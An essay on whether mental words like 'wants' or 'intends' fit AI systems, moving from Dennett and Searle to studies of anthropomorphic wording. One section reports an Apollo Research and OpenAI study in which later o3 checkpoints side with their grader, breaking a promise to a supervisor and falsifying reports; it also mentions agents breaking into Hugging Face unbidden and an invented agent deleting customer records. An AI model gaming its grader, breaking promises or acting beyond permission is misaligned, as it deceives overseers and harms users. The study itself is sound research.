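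A puppet is a harder case for Dennett's view. Children at a puppet show can predict fairly well that Mr Punch will hit the policeman, but only the puppeteer has intentions. Dennett could reply that these predictions fail when something interrupts the puppeteer, and that treating the puppeteer as the agent works better. That reply helps only when we can find a puppeteer, and it isn't clear whether a language model has one.

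### Searle's reply

Searle thought that Dennett had left out the difference between having a mental state and seeming to have one. His objection concerns intentionality, the technical term for being about something. An intention to visit Leeds has intentionality because it is about Leeds, but beliefs and fears have it too. Jafarov (2019), in *Intentionality and Perception*, explains that Searle distinguished three kinds. A thirsty woman's desire for water has intrinsic intentionality. The words "I want water" have derived intentionality, which comes from the minds of the people who use them. A dry lawn that "wants water" has only as-if intentionality, meaning it is not really about anything.

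In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, Searle argues that running a program can't be enough to make a mind, because a program is defined by its formal structure alone, whereas a mind has content of its own. He meant the Chinese room to show this. On this view, the chess program, like the lawn, doesn't want anything, even if it is useful to say that it wants the queen.

Searle held that a state is about something only if it could in principle become conscious. He also held that a creature is either conscious or not, and said he had no idea whether fleas or snails are. Dennett (1993), in *Review of Searle, The Rediscovery of the Mind*, responds with an example. Suppose neuroscientists find one state in a spider's nervous system that varies with the position of a fly in the web, and another that varies with the best route to the fly. They would naturally say that these states represent the fly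 and the route. On Searle's view, they could be right only if spiders are conscious, even if the nerves are the same either way. Dennett asks how the neuroscientists are supposed to know whether spiders are conscious.

This shows that Searle's distinction is hard to apply, but it could still be real, just as a coin at the bottom of the sea has landed heads or tails even if nobody will ever look. The spider example also shows that anyone who only wants to predict the spider's next move can ignore the distinction. Searle and Dennett could give a chess player the same warning about the queen, but they would disagree about whether losing could matter to the program.

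### The actor and the part

In a 2023 paper, the computer scientist Murray Shanahan and two colleagues suggested that a chatbot plays a character. This lets us keep the useful descriptions without ascribing intentions to the model. If the chatbot writes "I want to help you", the wish belongs to the character, much as the wish for revenge belongs to Hamlet and not to the actor.

The paper's best example is a game of twenty questions. The chatbot says it has thought of an object and answers the player's questions until the player gives up. It then names an object that fits all its answers. But if the player regenerates that reply, the chatbot may name a different object that fits just as well. The chatbot therefore seems to have been playing the part of someone who had an object in mind from the start, as an honest human player would.

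In *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, Shevlin (2026), who objected to the AP's rule, compares this view with two others. The views differ on whether language models have any mental states and whether users should ascribe such states to them. People who regard the models as "mindless machines" answer no to both questions, often because they think a description of the mechanism makes mental words redundant. The role-play view also denies that the ascriptions are literally true, but allows them as useful guides, like our talk about characters in novels. Shevlin develops a third view, on which language models may be "minimal cognitive agents" that have, to a limited degree, something like beliefs and desires.

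Shevlin thinks the argument from mechanism is too quick, because it treats all mental concepts alike. Some are "deep", meaning they depend on how a thing works inside. Others, such as belief and desire, are "shallow" and depend much less on this. A follower of Searle would deny that belief is shallow, so the distinction restates part of Searle's disagreement with Dennett.

Shevlin has two objections to the role-play view. One is that people find it hard to keep up the pretence with products that companies design to seem human. In a survey of more than 3,000 people in seventy countries, about a third said they had at some point believed their chatbot was conscious. This is a good reason for designers to be careful, but a chatbot's performance doesn't become real because people forget that it is a performance.

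The stronger objection is that role play normally requires a player with intentions of their own who decides to act the part. Either the model is such a player, and so has intentions after all, or "role play" is itself a metaphor and we still need to know what the model is doing.

The consequences of the performance also matter. An actor who plays a thief on stage gives the wallet back afterwards. If he played the thief in the street every day and kept the wallets, being in character would be no defence, and it would be hard to say how he differed from a thief. Similarly, a chatbot in a story can only describe a theft, but an agent with access to a bank account can steal from it, and the owner loses the money whether the intention belonged to the model or to its role.

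We can still test whether an aim belongs to a role or to the model playing it, because a player can drop a role. If changing one line in the prompt turns a scheming character into a candid one and the scheming stops, it is reasonable to attribute the scheming to the role. If the same aim appears whichever character the prompt describes, it more plausibly belongs to the model. Many cases will fall between these, which fits Shevlin's view that such states come in degrees.

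### Two arguments about the model itself

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether language models have beliefs, desires and intentions. They argue that this requires internal representations of the world and stable dispositions to act on them. They find strong evidence for the internal representations. For example, classifiers that read the board from Othello-GPT's internal activity were wrong only 1.7% of the time.

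However, an intention requires more than representations. A street map represents a city but has no goals. Othello-GPT's record of the board helps it make legal moves but is no evidence that it is trying to win. The argument therefore depends mainly on the second premise, that a chatbot's writing is stable enough to be best explained as the pursuit of goals. Goldstein and Levinstein find the behaviour of models in games suggestive, but leave the question open.

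They are right to be cautious about games. The rules of a game state what counts as winning, so a model may only be working out what somebody who wanted to win would do, as a person can solve a chess problem without caring who wins. Better evidence would come from changing the circumstances so that the same goal requires different actions. If the agent booking the train intends to get the cheapest ticket, it should switch when a cheaper train appears at the last minute, but not just because a site describes a more expensive ticket as a bargain. Agents that keep working around obstacles for hours, as OpenAI's did when they broke into Hugging Face, come closer to meeting this standard than a model that makes a few good moves in a game.

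Hattiangadi and Schoubye, by contrast, argue that language models lack the intentions they would need to mean anything. In their example, Sita sees what she believes is an animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment and assumes she means that. Most people would still judge that what Sita said is false, so her intention must help to determine what her words meant. They then extend the argument to all words. Any sound could have meant anything, and even a settled word like "boot" can have a different meaning in Britain than in Canada, so something about the speaker must determine which meaning applies.

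If we accept this, a model's outputs are meaningless only if the model has no such intentions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye give two reasons to think it has none. The first is Bender and Koller's objection to training on text alone, which no longer applies to the many models that also train on images. The second is that the way models train and process information does not produce the right attitudes.

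We can examine the second reason with the method from the game of twenty questions. Suppose a chatbot writes, "A bat is stuck in the window," and we ask whether the bat is alive. We delete the answer and ask again, a hundred times. If half the answers are yes and half are no, nothing in the model had settled which kind of bat the sentence was about, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right about that sentence. If the sentence came in the middle of a story about a cricket match, the answer will probably be no every time. In that case something had settled which kind of bat it was, as Sita's intention does in their example.

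They could reply that this "something" only connects words with other words, and that an intention to talk about bats requires a connection to the bats themselves. This is the open dispute about whether understanding requires contact with things. But the premise that language models never have the relevant intentions looks too general, since the test would give different results for different sentences.

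### Whose side a model takes

In July 2026, researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI published an experiment that puts an intention word to this kind of test. Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which an automatic grader scores a model's answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. They hope the model will come to aim at what its users and developers want, but it might instead aim at whatever the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards the right things, both aims lead to the same behaviour, so watching the model won't show which one it has.

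Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two aims by changing what the model believed. They trained it further on thousands of invented memos, news articles, academic papers and other documents that described what the grader and some other party wanted, but never how an AI behaved in response. They could not just describe the grader's wishes in the prompt, because models sometimes recognize such a description as a test and choose the answer they expect to look good.

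The first experiments used matters of programming style that make no difference to what a program does, such as whether to put text in single or double quotation marks. One copy of the model trained on documents in which the grader prefers double quotation marks and the users prefer single ones. A second copy trained on the reverse. The measure is the difference between the two copies:

gap = (rate of double marks when the grader prefers them) − (rate of double marks when the users prefer them)

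A model that ignores both parties would have a gap of about zero, and one that always follows the grader would have a gap of 100 percentage points. The parties' preferences must conflict because in earlier trials, when the documents described only one party's preference, models inferred that the others shared it. A model that started to use double marks might therefore have been trying to please its users.

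The researchers checked the method on three versions of another model. They had trained one to please graders, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party each time. On three other sets of tasks, it wrongly showed the version trained to please users leaning slightly towards the grader.

They then applied it to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. On average across 14 sets of programming tasks, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones, whether the grader was set against the users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. When the grader was not one of the two parties, the gap changed much less, so training had not just made the model more responsive to authority in general.

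The most striking result concerns honesty. In this task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then finds that it can't finish its work without the tool. The documents set the grader against OpenAI's leadership. The table shows how often each version broke its promise:

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Gap |
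|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was already breaking its promise at close to the higher rate before it trained on any documents. Its behaviour changed because it learned that the grader rewards honesty, even though its developers' leaders supposedly wanted the opposite. The same pattern appeared in a second task, which pressures the model to falsify reports.

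"The late version was trying to satisfy the grader" is a fair description of these results. It passes something close to McCarthy's test for deliberate action, because when the researchers changed what the model believed about the grader, its action changed too. They tried to keep everything else fixed by matching the length and number of the documents on each side. But training on about 20 million tokens may have changed other things, and they did not compare the models broadly on unrelated tasks.

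The result depends on both a belief and an aim. A gap of zero could have meant that the model had no interest in the grader, or that it failed to recall the documents while working. Højmark and colleagues found that models could often state what they had learned when asked but did not always use it in a task. A large gap is therefore much easier to interpret than a small one.

The experiment doesn't show whether a model pursues the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding further changes to itself. Nor does it show that the model felt tempted. It covers mostly short tasks and one training run, and the versions tested were not the o3 that OpenAI released. Someone who prefers Shanahan's view can say that the model was playing a character who likes to please graders. Even so, this is at least a role that the model plays steadily and acts on, since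 no prompt had assigned it that character and the tendency grew over months of work on quite different problems.

### What an as-if claim puts at risk

Someone who says only that a thing behaves as if it had an aim still asserts that it will tend to do what serves that aim, in new situations as well as familiar ones. They also assert that it would act differently if its information or options changed. The claim about the lectern adds nothing to what we already expect a lectern to do.

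"It wants your queen" means more than that. Suppose the player moves her queen to safety. If the program goes after the queen again, the warning was good, even if Searle is right and the program wants nothing. If it ignores the queen and checkmates the king, as it had been preparing to do for ten moves, the warning was wrong, even if the program has real desires. Similarly, if o3's late version had broken its promise equally often whatever the grader rewarded, it would have been false to say it was acting as if it wanted to satisfy the grader.

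## Choosing words for a reader

Once writers know what they can truthfully say about a machine with a mental word, they can keep the word, qualify it, define it or replace it.

A mental word is worth keeping when it is true in its ordinary sense, or when nothing else says the same thing as briefly. Jessica Hullman, in *As our daily lives involve ever more sophisticated computers*, cites McCarthy's view that describing a machine in human terms is worthwhile when no other wording would be as convenient. Everyone knows what "The dog wants to go out" means about the dog, but Hullman doubts that people are as careful with chatbots. A suicidal person may assume that a chatbot understands the situation and knows what is best, because it writes as though it did.

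Hullman would therefore qualify some words, using "so-called reasoning" or "fake reasoning" for the steps a model writes out, though neither phrase describes what those steps are. "So-called" leaves open whether the steps are reasoning, whereas "fake" means they are not, which is hard to defend when they lead to a new theorem.

A writer can define a mental word in one line, as in "The assistant remembers your name, meaning that the app saves it and adds it to each new conversation." But a reader who has forgotten the definition three pages later will fall back on the ordinary meaning. Definitions work better in contracts and research papers, whose readers turn back to check, than in headlines.

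### The case for replacement

Emily Bender and Nanna Inie would replace nearly all mental words for machines. In an article for Tech Policy Press, they argue that such words oversell systems that are likely to disappoint, and hide the responsibility of the people who build and use them. They would discuss what a chatbot is "good for" instead of what it is "good at", because "good at" suggests a skill. They expect the new phrases to feel awkward at first, but people learn ways of speaking from one another, so the phrases can become normal.

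With Peter Zukerman, they studied scientific texts, news articles and company blog posts for *De-anthropomorphizing "AI"*, which appeared in the journal First Monday in 2026. Glessmer, in *Currently reading Inie et al. (2026)*, summarizes their eight categories of anthropomorphic language and some of their substitutes. Bender and Inie (2026), in *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization*, explain more of them:

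| Category | Example | Substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking | speech recognition | automatic transcription |
| Products of thinking | the model shows bias | the model reflects bias |
| Emotion | ChatGPT struggles | none |
| Communication | answer | output |
| Agency | ChatGPT assisted students | the students used ChatGPT |
| Human roles | tutor | a description of the tool and its use |
| Names and pronouns | who's right? | is the machine output correct? |
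| Biology | the model consumes data | data is used in setting model weights |

Bender and Inie admit that some substitutes are long and clunky. They think this can be an advantage, because a longer phrase makes people stop and consider what the technology does.

### What the substitutes keep and lose

Some substitutes are more informative than the words they replace. "Automatic transcription" makes clear to a customer that speech goes in and text comes out, while "speech recognition" could also describe a program that identifies the speaker. "Image labeling" is better than "image recognition" for the same reason.

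Other replacements lose information. Bender and Inie would replace "hallucination" with "undesirable output", because to hallucinate is to perceive something that isn't there, and they hold that software perceives nothing. But "undesirable output" also covers insults and correct answers in the wrong language. A lawyer who reads that a program sometimes gives undesirable output won't know to check whether the cases it cites exist. If she read that it sometimes invents sources, she would know to check, and that wording doesn't suggest that the program perceives anything.

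They also suggest "success condition" for "goal". This works for a chess program, whose designers specify what counts as winning, but not for the later version of o3, which behaved as if it aimed to satisfy its grader even when OpenAI's leadership supposedly wanted something else. A writer needs one term for what the developers wanted and another for what the model pursued, and "success condition" covers at most the first. "Good for" has a similar gap, because a model may be good at guessing passwords even though nobody wants to use it for that, and a security team needs to know about the ability.

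A substitute can also bring in a new metaphor. Saying that a model "reflects" the bias in its training text compares it to a mirror, which adds nothing, but a model may exaggerate that bias. Bender and Inie propose replacing "AI agent" with "probabilistic, unverified software manipulator", partly because they like its ugly acronym, and they invite better ideas. "Manipulator" is an unfortunate choice because in ordinary English it usually means a scheming person.

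The advice to make people the agents in a sentence needs similar care. "The students used ChatGPT" restores the students as agents but leaves out whether ChatGPT helped them. "OpenAI used agents to break into Hugging Face" would be false, because nobody at OpenAI had ordered the break-in. "Data is used in setting model weights" avoids calling the model hungry but doesn't mention the engineers who chose the data.

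Bender and Inie offer no substitutes for emotional words because they hold that computers have no emotions to describe. But "ChatGPT struggles with long sums" is usually a remark about results, so a writer could replace it with "ChatGPT often gets long sums wrong". Someone who had to "coax" a program into producing a table could say that it took four attempts.

The programme of replacing mental words rests on the assumption that they are false of machines. Where they are false, a writer can replace them without losing anything true. But if a model literally understands some number theory, writing that it "outputs text about number theory" leaves out the most important fact about the model.

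### Whether wording changes minds

Much of the case for replacing mental words depends on what readers conclude from them, which researchers can measure. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment on this, reported in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* They recruited people in the United States with no background in computer science and kept the answers of the 815 who passed a reading test. Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages from three published articles.

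In the main part of the experiment, the articles concerned either language models or recommendation systems, the programs that suggest films and purchases. The researchers edited each set into two versions with the same content. For example, one version says nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", and the other refers to "the mechanisms behind them". They compared how far each version moved its readers:

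effect = (change after the anthropomorphic version) − (change after the plain version)

The 13 measures included who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether humans may lose control of it, whether it will match doctors and teachers, and whether it is good for society. For each measure, the researchers calculated a Bayes factor, which compares the probability of the results if the wording had an effect with their probability if it had none. It can provide evidence that there is no effect, whereas an ordinary significance test can only fail to find one.

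With both technologies combined, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of the 13 measures and was inconclusive on the other, whether AI will be as good as human teachers. For language models alone, the evidence for an effect on that measure was weak. Of the other 12 measures, the evidence favoured no effect on seven and was inconclusive on five.

To check whether half an hour of reading could change people's views at all, Hou and colleagues gave another 97 participants articles warning of catastrophic risks from AI. These readers became clearly more negative about AI's effect on society, with a Bayes factor of about 147,000 in favour of a change. They also became less confident in safety testing, but that result is harder to interpret because the questions about testing were different before and after the reading. (This is less of a problem for the main comparison, since both groups answered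 the same questions.) The warnings did not noticeably change how much responsibility people gave to users or developers, so the check shows that one session can change people's general opinions of AI, but not that it can change how they assign blame.

Hou and colleagues stress that their study covered one session in one country, and that wording might still have a small effect or one that builds up over years. About 89% of participants had already used a chatbot, so most could weigh the article's choice of verbs against their own experience.

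An earlier experiment on trust had much the same result. In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024) showed 954 people pairs of short descriptions of invented products, such as two online health services. One description in each pair was anthropomorphic and the other plain, and participants chose the product they would trust more. When they imagined using the products themselves, they chose the anthropomorphic description 2,544 times and the plain one 2,441 times (51% against 49%), a difference that could easily be chance.

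Preferences varied by product. People tended to prefer the anthropomorphic wording for recommendation systems and personal assistants, and in one of the two studies they preferred the plain wording for drones. Age was the only personal characteristic related to these preferences, mainly because people aged 61 to 65 favoured the anthropomorphic versions. With so many comparisons, a few such differences would probably appear by chance. Many participants explained their choice by what could go wrong. One trusted a product more because it dealt with hobbies, while the other product dealt with money.

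Other researchers have found clear effects, usually when they changed more than the wording or gave people little other information. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) assigned 470 people to watch either no video or a video of about five minutes that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how far the models had each of 40 mental capacities. Those who watched the companion video gave an average rating of 2.76, compared with 2.40 for everyone else. The difference remained when the researchers left out the five capacities the video mentioned, and it appeared again in a second study with 604 people.

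The ratings also show how people group mental words. Remembering and knowing went together with doing computations, and people rated these abilities fairly high whichever video they had watched. Having intentions and beliefs went together with emotional capacities and received low ratings.

The companion video described language models as potential social partners with intentions of their own, while the tool video explained which tasks they suit. Because the videos made different claims about the models, the experiment shows that people respond to what they hear, much as the readers of the catastrophe articles did. It also counts against a simple link between human-like descriptions and trust, since people who watched the companion video trusted the models' answers less than those who watched the tool video (averages of 4.31 and 4.77).

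Names can matter when people know little else. In *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2021) ran two experiments, with 397 and 622 people, in which they called a decision-making system an "algorithm", a "robot", a "sophisticated statistical model" or another such term. The name affected how complex people thought the system was and how much they trusted it. Participants had only the name to go on when they judged complexity, whereas Hou's readers had several pages explaining how the system works. A headline or product label is closer to Langer's experiment, so careful wording probably matters most there.

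### Three possible harms

Critics of anthropomorphic language fear that it will make people expect too much of machines, shift blame away from companies, and give machines undeserved moral standing. Evidence about one of these harms is not evidence about the others.

Most of the experiments concern expectations, including trust and predictions about doctors and teachers. The results suggest that changing the wording alone has little effect on people who already have other information.

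For lawmakers, the most important harm is confusion about who is to blame. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* warns that responsibility seems less clear when a system is said to have "decided" something than when a company is said to have configured, tested and deployed the system. Hou and colleagues asked participants to read about various accidents and rank the user, the developer and the AI system by blame, and found no effect of wording. But the accidents were not in the articles, so the experiment did not test how the wording used to describe an accident affects blame for it.

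Petersen and Almor tested this in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (2025). They had 122 students read about "Dr. A.I.", which gave dangerous medical advice that led to a death. In one version, Dr. A.I. "made an error when it recommended" the cure. The other version made the company more prominent and described the program as its tool. Petersen and Almor report that the first version reduced the share of responsibility students assigned to the company. But the company's average responsibility rating was slightly higher in that version, at 72 out of 100 against 69. The reported effect appears only in a statistical model that includes the students' experience with AI, so it is weak evidence. In a later dissertation, Petersen (2025) found that describing a system as an agent can make it seem more responsible for good outcomes as well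 as bad ones.

Responsibility can also move from one person to another. In 2018 the auction house Christie's sold a portrait made with AI for $432,500. All the money went to the art collective that had selected and printed the image, and none to the programmer whose code the collective had apparently adapted. Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, told participants about a similar case, describing the AI either as an artist's tool or as an artist. When the AI was described as an artist, people gave more responsibility to it and to the technologist who had created the learning algorithm, and less to the human artist. If a company is in the technologist's position, describing its AI as an artist would increase the responsibility people give the company, whereas critics fear a decrease.

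How much people blame a company also depends on how researchers ask the question. According to Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds if they seem human*, people who saw a mind in an AI system tended to blame the company less when they had to divide the blame between the parties, but not when they rated each party separately. If someone has 100 points to divide and gives 30 to the machine, only 70 are left for everyone else, even if they think the company is just as guilty as before.

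None of these experiments measured moral standing. Chen and colleagues came closest, because people who believe that a model has feelings may also come to believe that it is wrong to hurt it. But the companion video raised the average rating for emotional capacities only to 2.15 out of 7, and nobody asked the participants whether they owed the models anything. To test this directly, researchers would have to ask, for instance, whether it is wrong to insult or delete a chatbot.

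### Four sentences for three readers

The AP, whose rule against such language started the 2026 dispute, also tells journalists what to write instead. As Columbia Journalism Review reports, they should explain how well a system performs, who built it and who could be affected. These are good questions for any reader, but readers need different amounts of each answer. The facts in these examples are invented:

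| Original | Lay reader | Technical reader | Court |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot remembers your allergy. | The app saves a note of your allergy and uses it in new chats until you delete it. | The application stores the allergy in a database and adds it to the context window of each new conversation. The weights do not change. | On March 3 the company's software saved the note "allergic to nuts". On June 10 it left the note out of the text that it sent to the model. |
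| The model understands drug interactions. | In the hospital's test, the model was right about 94 of 100 pairs of drugs. It does not check doses unless you ask. | The model classified 94 of 100 drug pairs correctly. None of them was in its training data, and rewording the questions changed two answers. | The company told the hospital that the model "understands drug interactions". It had tested pairs of drugs but not doses. |
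| The AI decided to refuse her loan. | The bank refused her a loan because its software rated her as a high risk. | The model estimated a 31% chance of default. The bank's system automatically refuses anyone above 25%. | The bank set the limit at 25%, chose not to have employees review refusals, and refused her application on May 4. |
| The agent panicked and deleted the records. | The AI agent was trying to fix an error when it deleted the customer records. Nobody had told it to delete them. | After failing three times to save a file, the agent ran a delete command on the live database. It had written that this would free disk space. | The company let the agent delete customer records without approval. At 2:14 p.m. the agent deleted 4,000 of them. No employee had instructed it to do so. |

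"Remembers" is probably true of the chatbot, and it would be adequate for a lay reader. The new sentence is better because it tells her how to make the app forget. An engineer needs to know where the information is to correct it. A general statement about what the chatbot remembers is of little use to a court dealing with a recipe that made someone ill, because the court needs to know what the software did on the day.

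The lay version of the second sentence gives the score and mentions the gap, because a nurse might otherwise rely on the model for doses too. The technical version adds evidence that the model did not just repeat stored answers. A researcher could reasonably use "understands" after defining it by these tests. The version for a court must quote the original word, because the dispute is about what the company led the hospital to expect. If the writer replaced it with "classifies pairs of drugs", the record would no longer show what the company promised.

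Saying that the loan software "decided" may be true in some sense, but it leaves out the bank. The applicant needs to know whom to complain to, so her version makes the bank the subject. The technical reader's version gives the estimate and the limit separately, because an error in either could have caused a wrong refusal. The court's version lists what the bank could have done differently.

"Panicked" implies fear, for which there is no evidence here, and may also sound like an excuse. "Trying" can stay in the lay version because it implies that the agent would have behaved differently if there had been no error to fix, which someone could check. The technical version gives the evidence for that claim so that readers can judge it. The court needs to know that the company gave permission but nobody gave an order. "The company used an AI agent to delete the records" would make the company's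 involvement clear, but it would wrongly suggest that someone there meant to delete them.
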